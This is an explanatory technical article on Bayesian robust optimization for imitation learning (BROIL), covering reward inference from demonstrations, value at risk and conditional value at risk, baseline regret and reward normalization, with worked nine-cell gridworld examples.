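# Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning: balancing expected return against conditional value at risk

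## Learning a reward from demonstrations, and what stays uncertain

Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning (BROIL) chooses how a robot or other automated agent should act after it has learned a task from demonstrations. Several goals usually fit the demonstrated behaviour, and a course of action that serves one of them well may serve another badly. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, proposed choosing a single course of action by two criteria: how well it does on average over the plausible goals, and how well it does under the worst of them. The user sets how much weight each criterion gets. Investors have long made a similar trade-off between expected gain and the size of a bad loss.

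### The task as a Markov decision process

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

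Take a grid of nine cells, a cut-down relative of the red-and-white gridworld in which Brown and colleagues tried out BROIL:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | white | white | white (agent starts) |
| Middle | white | white (demonstrator starts) | red |
| Bottom | white | white | exit |

The state is the agent's current cell. The agent can move up, down, left or right, moves never fail, and the task ends at the exit. Until then, the agent collects the reward of its current cell at each step. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ = 0.95. The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects under a given reward function.

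Rewards in this literature are mostly linear in a set of features, r = Φw. The matrix Φ has a row for each state-action pair and a column for each feature, and the vector w holds one weight per feature. The nine-cell grid has two features, white and red. For highway driving, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) suggests features such as whether the car has just hit another car or is in the middle lane. The linear form is still flexible, because the features can be complicated nonlinear functions of what the agent observes.

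With a linear reward, the weights come out of the expectation. Write φ(s, a) for the row of Φ that belongs to state s and action a:

return = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)ᵀw] = (E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)])ᵀw = μ(π)ᵀw

The vector μ(π) holds the feature counts of policy π, which are the expected discounted amounts of each feature that the policy collects. The return is the dot product of μ(π) and the weights w, so it depends on the policy only through μ(π) and on the goal only through w.

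From the top right corner of the grid, the agent can walk straight down through the red cell or go around through the middle column. On the shortcut, it collects the reward for one white cell and then the reward for one red cell, discounted once. On the detour, it collects the rewards for four white cells. Suppose white has a weight of −1, a small penalty for every step, and red has one of two possible weights.

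| Route | White count | Red count | Return if red is −1.5 | Return if red is −11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1.00 | 0.95 | −2.43 | −11.45 |
| Detour | 3.71 | 0 | −3.71 | −3.71 |

The shortcut is better than the detour as long as the penalty for red is less than about 2.85 times the penalty for white.

### Why demonstrations leave many rewards possible

If someone could write down the reward weights w, ordinary planning could find the policy, but often nobody can. Abbeel and Ng remark that they drive competently but could not state the reward function for driving well, with exact weights on factors such as following distance, speed and lane changes. Imitation learning replaces the hand-written reward with demonstrations.

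Behavioural cloning, the direct way to imitate an expert, uses supervised learning to map states to actions. It takes little computation and works where the demonstrations are dense, but elsewhere it has no expert actions to copy. One baseline that Abbeel and Ng tested repeats the expert's action in any state where it has seen the expert, and picks an action at random in all others.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function under which the demonstrations make sense, then plans a policy for that reward. The policy also covers states the demonstrator never entered. This takes more computation than copying the demonstrator's actions directly, and it usually requires a model or simulator of the environment.

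This inference has no unique answer. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and that set is large. University lecture slides by Martin give two simple examples. A reward that is the same in every state fits any behaviour, and a reward R fits the same behaviour as 5R. The second ambiguity is harmless because both rewards lead to the same policy, but others matter. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a four-state example in which the expert keeps returning to a state s₁, from which the next move leads by chance to s₁, s₂ or s₃. A high reward at any one of these three states would explain the expert's policy.

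More data does not remove this kind of doubt. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) inferred rewards for a three-by-three grid from 50 demonstrated steps, a lot for nine cells. The cell that ended the task had a true reward of +10, but the data were compatible with both positive and mildly negative values, because an expert may head for that cell either to collect its reward or to get away from the other cells.

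Scarce data adds a second kind of uncertainty, which is greatest in states the demonstrator never visited. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, August 2026) reports tests on random grids of 64 cells, with five demonstrations of five steps each. These demonstrations cover at most 25 cells, so the rewards of many others remain highly uncertain.

However, demonstrations can reveal something about a state they never visit. The 2024 grid also had a cell worth −30 that no demonstration entered. Methods with a model of how moves work could infer that the cell was bad because the expert went out of its way to avoid it. A method without such a model learned nothing about the cell.

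In the nine-cell grid, suppose the demonstrator starts in the centre, steps down and then steps right into the exit. Going right through red and then down would have taken just as many steps. If the demonstrator is sensible, this choice shows that red is worse than white, but not whether it is 1.5 times or 11 times as bad. The demonstrator doesn't need to know this to choose a route from the centre, but an agent that starts in the top right corner does.

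### A probability distribution over rewards

Earlier methods used an extra rule to pick one reward function from those compatible with the demonstrations, whereas Ramachandran and Amir assigned probabilities to all of them. Their method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over reward functions before any demonstrations are seen. The prior can be uniform within bounds if nothing is known about the reward. A Gaussian or Laplacian prior suits tasks in which most states have negligible reward, and a Beta prior suits planning tasks in which a few goal states have high reward and the rest have low reward.

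The second ingredient is a model of the demonstrator. Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, under reward function R. The Boltzmann likelihood makes actions with higher Q* exponentially more probable:

P(D | R) = ∏ exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b))

The product runs over the state-action pairs in the demonstrations D, and the sum runs over all actions b available in state s. The parameter β describes how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they approach the optimal policy. Researchers usually assume that they know β, as *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) notes. The product form also assumes that the demonstrator pursues one fixed reward and does not change behaviour over time.

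Bayes' theorem then gives the reward posterior, the distribution over reward functions after seeing the demonstrations:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R)

In the nine-cell grid, a demonstration can leave the posterior close to the prior. Let the prior give probability 0.9 to a red weight of −1.5 and 0.1 to a red weight of −11, with white at −1 in both cases. With β = 1, the demonstrator's first step, down instead of right into red, has probability 0.51 under the mild weight and 0.74 under the severe one. The second step is equally probable under both. The posterior probability of the severe weight rises from 0.10 to 0.14. With β = 10, which models a far more reliable demonstrator, the first step has a probability of at least 0.99 under either weight, and the posterior hardly differs from the prior. A good demonstrator would avoid red at this cell under either weight, so the step is almost no evidence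 about how bad red is.

Multiplying all rewards by some factor has the same effect on the likelihood as multiplying β by it, so a value of β means little unless the scale of the rewards is fixed. Brown and colleagues rescale every weight vector to length 1 and use β = 10, which they regard as fairly small because it still allows for occasional errors by the demonstrator. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) still uses the linear reward and the Boltzmann expert, but relaxes the assumption that all demonstrators share the same weights.

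The posterior almost never has a formula that one can work with directly. In practice, practitioners approximate it with a finite list of reward functions R₁, …, R_N, called reward samples, each with a probability, typically 1/N. Producing the samples takes a lot of computation, and their errors carry over into the policy. BROIL accepts a list from any source, including a prior learned on earlier tasks or a posterior built around a reward function that a human designer wrote down imperfectly.

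### Risk from ignorance and risk from chance

Two kinds of risk can make a policy's outcome uncertain. Aleatoric risk comes from chance in the environment. In the gridworlds of Abbeel and Ng, for example, every action fails 30% of the time and sends the agent in a random direction, so even an agent that knows the reward perfectly cannot be sure of its path. Epistemic risk comes from not knowing the reward function. More demonstrations can reduce epistemic risk, but they have no effect on aleatoric risk.

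BROIL addresses only epistemic risk, which here comes from uncertainty about the reward. The return is already averaged over randomness in the environment, so a policy has a single return under each reward sample, and BROIL measures risk from how that return varies across samples. It therefore does not penalize a policy whose outcomes vary widely because of slippery floors, compared with a steadier policy that has the same average. Brown and colleagues contrast BROIL with other risk-averse imitation methods, which focus on randomness in the environment and try to copy a careful expert's caution. BROIL does not try to match the demonstrator's attitude to risk, and its policies can in principle be safer than the demonstrations.

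Rewards can themselves be random, but the Boltzmann model depends on a reward only through its expectation. Demonstrations can therefore inform the agent only about the expected reward of a state, and the posterior describes uncertainty about that expectation.

### What the average ignores

Given a reward posterior, the obvious thing to do is to maximize the mean return over it. For a linear reward this takes two lines:

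E[μ(π)ᵀw] = μ(π)ᵀE[w], because μ(π) does not depend on w.

Hence the policy with the highest mean return is the optimal policy for the single reward function Φ E[w].

Ramachandran and Amir proved this for rewards in general, since the return is linear in the reward vector with or without features. One can therefore average the reward samples and solve an ordinary planning problem. They also claim that the same policy minimizes the expected loss against the optimal policy for every p-norm taken across states. That seems right only for p = 1, where the losses in different states add up. For larger p, the expected loss also depends on whether the losses in different states occur under the same reward function or under different ones, and the mean reward doesn't contain that information.

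This is convenient, but it ignores the spread of the posterior. In the nine-cell grid, with probability 0.9 on a red weight of −1.5 and 0.1 on −11, the mean weight is −2.45. Its magnitude is below the threshold of 2.85 times that of the white weight, so the agent takes the shortcut. It would do the same if it were certain that the red weight was −2.45. But under this posterior, the shortcut has a one in ten chance of a return of −11.45, while the detour guarantees −3.71.

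Planning for the mean is reasonable. On the 64-cell grids of Bajgar and colleagues (2026), policies planned for the mean of a carefully sampled posterior scored about 75 under the true reward, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the optimal policy 100. But that score is an average over a hundred grids, and in some applications average performance is not the main concern. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) make the same point for safety-critical domains, and call instead for a policy that comes close to the optimal return with high probability.

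How much the bad cases should count depends on the application. Brown and colleagues introduce their method with the examples of a self-driving car that detects an unknown object on the road ahead and a household robot vacuuming a floor with a pattern it has never seen. Formally, both machines face a new feature with a wide posterior over its weight.

The mean reward can't be relied on to make the car avoid the object, even if hitting it would be far worse than the alternatives. That would require the posterior to have the right magnitudes in its tail, and demonstrations determine magnitudes poorly. Scaling all weight vectors to length 1 also prevents any reward sample from being enormous. The caution therefore has to come from the objective. The car should treat the object as a hazard and slow down or change lanes if it safely can. The vacuum robot can be less cautious and keep cleaning,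 because a wrong guess about the floor does little harm.

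## The objective: mean return plus the average of the worst cases

BROIL makes an agent cautious by adding a second term to the mean return. It gives every policy the score

score = λ · (mean return) + (1 − λ) · (average return over the worst reward samples)

and looks for the policy with the highest score. The weight on the mean, λ, lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 only the mean counts, and at λ = 0 only the worst cases do. The second term is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which comes from finance, as does the simpler value at risk (VaR) on which it builds. Brown and colleagues also use this score with baseline regret, the policy's return minus the demonstrator's under the same reward sample, in place of the return.

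### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Take one policy and ten equally probable reward samples, and sort the policy's returns from worst to best:

| Reward sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | −12 | −7 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The mean return is −2. The user decides what counts as a worst case by setting a tail level α. The tail is the worst 1 − α share of the reward samples. With α = 0.8, the tail is the worst 20%, or samples 1 and 2.

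VaR is the return at the boundary of the tail. More exactly, it is the highest return that the policy reaches or exceeds with probability at least α:

VaR_α[X] = sup{x : P(X ≥ x) ≥ α}

Eight of the ten returns are −4 or higher, so VaR is −4. CVaR is the average return in the tail, which here is (−12 − 7)/2 = −9.5. With λ = 0.5, the policy's score is 0.5 · (−2) + 0.5 · (−9.5) = −5.75.

Higher is better for both measures, and CVaR is never above VaR. A higher α means a smaller, more extreme tail. At α = 0.95, the tail is the worst 5%, which some papers write as level 0.05. Risk-sensitive applications typically use an α of 0.9 or more. Ten samples are too few for that, because at α = 0.95 the tail would be half of one sample, and VaR and CVaR would both equal the worst return, −12. Brown and colleagues use 2,000 samples in their experiments, so a 5% tail contains 100.

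### Computing CVaR from a finite list

For a continuous distribution, CVaR is the expected return given that the return is no higher than VaR, E[X | X ≤ VaR]. This definition fails on a list of samples. Three of the returns above are no higher than −4, and they average −7.67, but they make up 30% of the probability instead of 20%. Leaving out the −4 gives the correct value at α = 0.8, but not at α = 0.75, where the tail consists of two and a half samples. The third sample should then get half weight, which gives (−12 − 7 − 2)/2.5 = −8.4.

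The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which the two mathematicians of that name published in 2000, handles all these cases:

CVaR_α[X] = max over σ of ( σ − E[(σ − X)₊] / (1 − α) )

Here (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, so E[(σ − X)₊] is the average amount by which the return falls short of σ. For the ten returns and α = 0.8, the formula gives:

| σ | Average shortfall below σ | σ − shortfall/0.2 |
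|---|---|---|
| −12 | 0 | −12 |
| −7 | 0.5 | −9.5 |
| −4 | 1.1 | −9.5 |
| −3 | 1.4 | −10 |
| −2 | 1.8 | −11 |

The maximum is −9.5, which matches the direct calculation. Raising σ slightly increases the first term by the same amount, but increases the shortfall only for samples below σ. The expression therefore rises as long as less than 1 − α of the probability lies below σ and falls once more than 1 − α does, so it peaks at the boundary of the tail, where σ equals VaR. In this example, exactly 20% of the probability lies below any σ between −7 and −4, so the peak is flat. At α = 0.75, the expression peaks only at σ = −4, where it equals the correct CVaR, −4 − 1.1/0.25 = −8.4.

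The expression is linear in σ between neighbouring sample returns, so a maximum always lies at one of the samples. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) uses this to find σ for a given policy by trying each sample return. The formula also lets an optimizer search for σ and the policy together, without first identifying which samples are in the tail.

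### Why CVaR and not VaR

VaR is easier to explain than CVaR, but it doesn't measure how bad the returns below its threshold are. If the worst return in the list were −100 instead of −12, VaR at α = 0.8 would still be −4, while CVaR would fall to −53.5.

The nine-cell grid has the same problem. With probability 0.9 on the mild red weight and 0.1 on the severe one, the shortcut has a VaR of −2.43 at α = 0.9, which is its return under the mild weight. The detour has a VaR of −3.71, so an agent that maximizes VaR takes the shortcut. It would do so even if the severe weight were −1,000 instead of −11. Maximizing the mean would rule out the shortcut in that case, so maximizing VaR can be less cautious than maximizing the mean. Raising α to 0.95 fixes this example, but the agent then ignores disasters with a probability below 5%.

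VaR is also not coherent. A coherent risk measure has four properties, which for returns read as follows:

- If one policy does at least as well as another under every reward sample, its risk measure is at least as high.
- Adding a constant to every return adds the same constant to the measure.
- Multiplying every return by a positive number multiplies the measure by that number.
- The measure of the sum of two returns is at least the sum of their measures.

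CVaR has all four, but VaR lacks the last one. Together with the scaling property, it means that a mixture of two policies never scores below the average of their two scores. An agent can mix two policies by tossing a coin at the start, and its expected return under each reward sample is then the average of the two. Suppose route A returns −10 under sample 1 and 0 under the other nine, and route B returns −10 under sample 2 and 0 under the other nine. At α = 0.9:

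| | Route A | Route B | Half-and-half mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| CVaR | −10 | −10 | −5 |

The mixture halves the worst loss, which improves CVaR. But it also increases the number of samples with a loss from one to two, which worsens VaR because the cutoff here excludes only one.

The example also shows why VaR is hard to optimize. Policies between the two routes have a lower VaR than either route, so an algorithm that improves the policy in small steps can get stuck on the worse one. Optimizing VaR also requires, in effect, choosing which reward samples to disregard. With 2,000 samples and α = 0.95, the optimizer may disregard 100, and there are more than 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose them. In *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, Delage and Mannor (2010) found that such criteria can be optimized efficiently for some forms of uncertainty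 but are "highly intractable" for others. Brown and colleagues cite this work for the result that optimizing VaR under uncertain rewards is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) credits Benati and Rizzi (2007) with a proof that VaR optimization in general is NP-hard.

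Commercial solvers can maximize VaR efficiently, however, when the uncertain rewards follow a known Gaussian distribution, which Delage and Mannor assume, as Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023) explain in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*. VaR then equals the mean return minus a fixed multiple of the return's standard deviation, and maximizing it is a second-order cone program, a standard type of convex problem. This reformulation does not hold for distributions in general, and a list of reward samples is not Gaussian.

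CVaR has its own weakness because it depends on the far end of the tail, where samples are few. Ruan and colleagues tested how much this matters with a choice between two actions. They drew 1,000 random rewards for each action from a Student's t-distribution, which produces extreme values far more often than a Gaussian, and made one action better by a fixed amount. The simulated decision maker picked the action with the higher estimated VaR or CVaR, both for the worst 10%. The fatter the tail, the more clearly VaR beat CVaR at identifying the better action.

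Ruan and colleagues therefore blend the mean with VaR. Their method also guards against errors in the reward distribution by planning for the worst distribution within a set distance of a reference distribution. In their experiments, it did better than BROIL on mean return and on VaR for the worst 5%, 10% and 15%. The higher mean return is the more interesting result, because a method that optimizes VaR should do better on VaR. Fat tails are probably less of a problem for BROIL when every weight vector has length 1, because returns in a finite task are then bounded, but a CVaR estimate from only a few tail samples is still unreliable.

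### VaR as a check on a finished policy

Computing the VaR of a given policy is easy because it only requires a sorted list. Before BROIL, Brown and Niekum (2017) used VaR to evaluate given policies in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their example is a hospital robot that learned from human demonstrations how to lift patients out of bed. Before relying on it, the hospital would want to know how far the robot's policy might fall short of the best policy for the demonstrator's true goal. If the possible shortfall is too large, the robot can ask for more demonstrations.

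For each reward sample, Brown and Niekum compute the policy loss, which is the return of the optimal policy for that sample minus the return of the robot's policy. High losses are bad, so the tail is now at the upper end, and VaR at α = 0.95 is the loss that 95% of the samples do not exceed. An estimate from N samples can be too low by chance. To allow for this, they go a little further up the sorted list, to position

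k = ⌈ Nα + z · √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½ ⌉

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With 2,000 samples, the bound is the 1,916th smallest loss instead of the 1,900th. The formula treats the samples as independent. Brown and Niekum generate them with a random walk through the possible weights, in which neighbouring samples resemble each other, so the margin may be somewhat too small. The stated confidence also covers only sampling error, not errors in the posterior.

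They compared this VaR bound with a bound for the worst possible reward function. If the absolute values of the reward weights sum to 1, the policy's loss relative to an optimal demonstrator is at most the largest difference between their counts for any single feature. This worst-case bound requires complete demonstrations, and often many of them, to estimate the demonstrator's feature counts. It also allows for reward functions that the demonstrations make very unlikely. On a grid navigation task and a simulated driving task, the VaR bound was tighter and more accurate. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) later used the VaR bound to choose which demonstrations a robot should ask for.

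A user can rank a few candidate policies with such a bound, but optimizing VaR over all policies is hard, as described above. BROIL avoids this difficulty by using CVaR instead. Other convex risk measures, such as entropic risk, would also work.

### A worst case over reweighted samples

Another way to read BROIL's score is as a mean return under a pessimistic posterior. Let p_i be the probability of reward sample i and x_i the policy's return under it. CVaR is the solution of a small minimization problem:

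CVaR = min Σ ξ_i x_i, subject to 0 ≤ ξ_i ≤ p_i/(1 − α) and Σ ξ_i = 1

This weighted average is lowest when the worst sample gets the maximum weight, then the next worst, and so on until the weights add up to 1. The samples used then have a total probability of 1 − α, so the result is the average over the tail.

The score adds λ Σ p_i x_i to (1 − λ) times this minimum. Since the first part does not depend on ξ, both fit into one sum with the weights q_i = λp_i + (1 − λ)ξ_i:

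score = min Σ q_i x_i, subject to λp_i ≤ q_i ≤ (λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α)) p_i and Σ q_i = 1

The bounds on q_i follow from those on ξ_i. Conversely, if λ is below 1, any q within these bounds corresponds to a permitted ξ = (q − λp)/(1 − λ), so the two problems have the same solution. At λ = 1, both bounds equal p_i and the score is the mean.

For the ten returns, with α = 0.8 and λ = 0.5, each weight may lie between 0.05 and 0.3. The weighted mean is lowest when each of the two worst samples has weight 0.3 and each of the other eight has weight 0.05. The two worst returns sum to −19 and the other eight sum to −1, so the lowest weighted mean is 0.3 · (−19) + 0.05 · (−1) = −5.75, the same score as before.

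BROIL therefore optimizes for the worst case over a limited set of posteriors, not over all possible rewards. At α = 0.95 and λ = 0.5, a reward sample's weight can range from 0.5 to 10.5 times its original probability. With λ = 0 and α close to 1, the limits disappear and the method plans for the single worst sample. No setting can add a reward function that is missing from the samples, because its probability is zero and reweighting only multiplies probabilities.

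The nine-cell grid shows how the reweighting changes a decision. At α = 0.95 and λ = 0.9, the probability of the severe red weight can rise from 0.10 to at most 0.19, because the mild weight must keep at least 0.9 times its original probability of 0.9. This lowers the average red weight from −2.45 to −3.31. The detour is better once the average falls below −2.85, so the agent goes around.

Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020) proved this identity in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, with λ as the weight on CVaR instead of on the mean. In their setting, the reward is known but the effects of actions on the state are uncertain. The proof uses only the returns and their probabilities, so it also applies to uncertain rewards. The blend is NP-hard to optimize in their setting because a policy's state visit frequencies differ between samples. When only the reward is uncertain,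 these frequencies are the same under every sample and the return is linear in them, which keeps BROIL's problem tractable.

Lobo and colleagues also show that if the posterior is right, the true return is on average at least as high as the score, because CVaR is never above the mean.

### When the returns are Gaussian

The score has a simple form if the posterior over the reward weights is Gaussian, with mean m and covariance matrix Σ. A policy with feature counts μ then has a Gaussian return with mean M = μᵀm and standard deviation s = √(μᵀΣμ).

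Write the return as M + sZ, where Z is a standard normal variable, and let z_α be its α-quantile. The tail consists of the cases with Z ≤ −z_α. The average of Z over these cases is −φ(z_α)/(1 − α), where φ is the standard normal density. With k = φ(z_α)/(1 − α), this gives

CVaR = M − k·s

score = λM + (1 − λ)(M − k·s) = M − (1 − λ)·k·s

VaR has the same form, with z_α in place of k:

| α | Multiplier for VaR (z_α) | Multiplier for CVaR (k) |
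|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 0.95 | 1.64 | 2.06 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.67 |

In this case, α and λ act as a single setting, because only the product (1 − λ)·k matters. For example, λ = 0.5 at α = 0.95 ranks policies the same way as λ = 0.61 at α = 0.99. The choice between VaR and CVaR also becomes unimportant, since maximizing VaR alone at α = 0.95 gives the same policy as BROIL with λ = 0.20 at that α.

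If only one feature has an uncertain weight, the penalty is (1 − λ)·k times the standard deviation of that weight times the absolute amount of the feature that the policy collects. When the car detects an unknown object, the objective therefore penalizes each plan in proportion to its risk of collision, even if the mean weight is harmless.

The Gaussian formula is only an approximation when returns are skewed. The ten returns have a standard deviation of 4.67, and k is 1.40 at α = 0.8, so the formula gives a CVaR of −8.54. The actual value is −9.5, because the bad returns lie further from the mean than the good ones.

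## Absolute return or return relative to the demonstrator

BROIL's score depends on what counts as a bad result. A return of −12 is comparatively good if the demonstrator would have earned −15 under the same reward function, even though it looks bad by itself. Brown and colleagues therefore apply the score either to the return or to baseline regret, which is the agent's return minus the demonstrator's, so higher is better despite the name. Javed and colleagues derive a policy gradient for both, but continue with return for simplicity.

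### Baseline regret from a few demonstrations

Under reward sample i, with weights wᵢ, a policy π has

baseline regret = μ(π)ᵀwᵢ − μ_Eᵀwᵢ

where μ_E holds the demonstrator's feature counts. The agent usually has only a few recorded demonstrations and not the demonstrator's full policy, so it estimates these counts by averaging over the m demonstrations:

μ̂_E = (1/m) Σ_demonstrations Σ_t γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)

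In the nine-cell grid, the single demonstration passes through two white cells, which gives a white count of 1 + 0.95 = 1.95 and a red count of 0. These feature counts are much easier to estimate than the demonstrator's occupancy, which has one entry for each state-action pair instead of one for each feature.

### What cancels

Written out by feature, the formula becomes

baseline regret = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (μⱼ(π) − μ̂ⱼ)

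If the policy collects a feature as much as the demonstrator did, that feature contributes nothing to the relative return, however uncertain its weight. A feature the demonstrator never encountered contributes its full count times its weight, as it does to the absolute return. If the policy collects less of a feature than the demonstrator did, the contribution has the opposite sign to the weight, so samples that give the feature a negative weight raise the policy's relative return.

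The Gaussian formula for the score changes in the same way. The standard deviation becomes √((μ − μ̂_E)ᵀΣ(μ − μ̂_E)), so a policy that matches the demonstrator's counts has no risk penalty.

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) gives a small example of why the choice matters. The reward is known, but the effects of actions are uncertain. An existing policy and a better one both pass through a state whose outcome is either +10 or −10, and the better policy earns 1 more elsewhere. A cautious test that compares the better policy's worst return, −9, with the existing policy's best, +10, rejects the improvement, even though the difference between the two policies is +1 whichever outcome is real.

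### An example in which the two forms disagree

Suppose the posterior for the nine-cell grid also includes a world in which every step carries a large penalty. The agent again starts in the top right corner and can take the shortcut through red or the detour around it.

| Reward sample (probability) | White, red weight | Return: shortcut | Return: detour | Demonstrator's return | Regret: shortcut | Regret: detour |
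|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (0.8) | −1, −1.5 | −2.43 | −3.71 | −1.95 | −0.48 | −1.76 |
| Costly steps (0.1) | −4, −5 | −8.75 | −14.84 | −7.80 | −0.95 | −7.04 |
| Severe red (0.1) | −1, −11 | −11.45 | −3.71 | −1.95 | −9.50 | −1.76 |

At α = 0.9, CVaR is each route's worst value in the table. For return, that is −11.45 for the shortcut and −14.84 for the detour, so an agent with λ = 0 prefers the shortcut. For baseline regret, the values are −9.50 and −7.04, so the agent prefers the detour. The demonstrator also walked on white cells, so subtracting its return cancels more than half of the detour's loss under costly steps. It never touched red, so most of the shortcut's loss under severe red remains.

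If the agent may choose its route at random, the best mixture of routes for the tail of return takes the shortcut about 80% of the time, while the best mixture for the tail of regret takes it about 38% of the time. The two forms differ in the same way in the larger gridworld of Brown and colleagues, where the regret form avoids red cells at low λ and the return form crosses one.

At λ = 1 the disagreement disappears. The mean regret is

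E[μ(π)ᵀw − μ̂_Eᵀw] = μ(π)ᵀE[w] − μ̂_EᵀE[w]

and the last term does not depend on the policy. In the example, the mean returns are −3.96 for the shortcut and −4.82 for the detour. Subtracting the demonstrator's mean return of −2.535 raises both equally, so the shortcut wins either way. In the CVaR term, by contrast, the demonstrator's return differs from sample to sample and can't be dropped. If the agent has to commit to one route, the regret form switches from the detour to the shortcut when λ exceeds 0.74.

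The two forms also agree at every λ if the demonstrator's return is the same under all reward samples, because subtracting a constant from every return lowers CVaR by the same constant. Petrik and colleagues prove a similar result for uncertain dynamics. If the effects of the existing policy's actions are known exactly, minimizing the worst-case regret relative to that policy is equivalent to maximizing the worst-case return.

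### Adding a constant to a reward sample

The zero point of a reward function is often arbitrary, and a short derivation shows how this affects the two forms. Take a task that never ends, and add a constant bᵢ to every reward in sample i. The return of every policy under that sample rises by

bᵢ + γbᵢ + γ²bᵢ + … = bᵢ/(1 − γ)

Adding a constant to every policy's return under a reward sample doesn't change how the policies rank under that sample. But if the constants differ between samples, they can change which samples have the lowest returns and therefore make up the tail. In baseline regret, the constant cancels because it appears in both the policy's return and the demonstrator's.

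Two equally probable samples are enough to show the effect. Let the tail be the single worst sample, and add 20 to all returns under sample 2:

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 2 after the shift | Worst return before | Worst return after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 2 | 22 | 2 | 10 |
| Policy B | 8 | 3 | 23 | 3 | 8 |
| Demonstrator | 9 | 2 | 22 | | |

Policy B has the better worst-case return before the shift, and policy A has the better one after it. The shift doesn't change the regrets, which are 1 and 0 for policy A and −1 and 1 for policy B, so the regret form picks A both times.

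Demonstrations cannot determine the constants bᵢ. In the Boltzmann likelihood, bᵢ raises the Q* of all actions equally, so it cancels out of the ratio. Any differences in bᵢ between samples therefore come from the prior or from how the features are coded.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues encountered this problem with feature coding in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They infer a posterior over rewards from the reward function a designer wrote for a training environment, then plan for the worst sample. Shifting all features by a fixed vector φ₀ adds a constant, wᵢᵀφ₀, to every reward in sample i, and this constant differs between samples. In their example, an agent chooses between two actions, and the features are shifted so that the second action's are all zero. The second action is then worth 0 under every sample, so the agent takes the first only if its reward is positive under every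 sample. They conclude that rewards need a reference point.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points in gridworlds where lava appears only after training: the agent's initial state, the feature counts the agent would have collected in training, and a measure of the total reward available across all trajectories. The training feature counts, which play the same role as the demonstrator's counts in BROIL, worked best. They attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps, and expect the best choice to vary with the situation.

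The cancellation also requires both returns to cover the same horizon. If the demonstration stops after T steps and the policy's return continues forever, bᵢγᵀ/(1 − γ) is left over. With γ = 0.95, this is about 12bᵢ for a 10-step demonstration and 0.12bᵢ for a 100-step one.

In a task that ends, adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which route is best even within a single sample, because it favors or penalizes longer routes. In the grid, adding 1 to both weights of the ordinary sample raises the reward to 0 for white cells and −0.5 for red cells. The detour then has a return of 0 and beats the shortcut, although the shortcut was better before. To keep the ranking of routes unchanged, a designer would have to keep adding the constant after the exit.

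### What unit length fixes

Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change its best policy either, but it does change how bad its bad outcomes look compared with those of other sampled reward functions. This affects both absolute return and baseline regret, since both are multiplied by the same number. Brown and colleagues prevent this rescaling by fixing the length of every weight vector at 1, and Brown and Niekum do so by requiring the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1.

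The choice between these two rules can matter. The next table shows the worst value of each route when the reward samples of the grid example are rescaled and their probabilities stay fixed. No rescaling changes which route is better under any one sample.

| Scaling of the weights | Worst return: shortcut, detour | Worst regret: shortcut, detour |
|---|---|---|
| As given | **−11.45**, −14.84 | −9.50, **−7.04** |
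| Costly-steps sample divided by 4 | −11.45, **−3.71** | −9.50, **−1.76** |
| Absolute values sum to 1 | **−0.97**, −1.65 | −0.79, **−0.78** |
| Length 1 | **−1.37**, −2.32 | **−0.86**, −1.10 |

Dividing one sample by 4 reverses the choice under the return form, and switching to the other normalization reverses the choice under the regret form. A user who wants to know how cautious a BROIL policy is should therefore check the scaling as well as α and λ.

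Restricting the weight vector to unit length rules out the all-zero reward and stops any sample from dominating the tail just because its weights are large. In the robot-arm task of Javed and colleagues, for example, the weight of a region that no demonstration entered can range only from −1 to +1. But infinitely many reward functions of unit length can still share an optimal policy, as Brown and Niekum point out for their own rule, and the loss of any other policy can differ between those reward functions. The result also depends on the units of the features, because measuring a distance in centimetres instead of metres changes which weight vectors have length 1.

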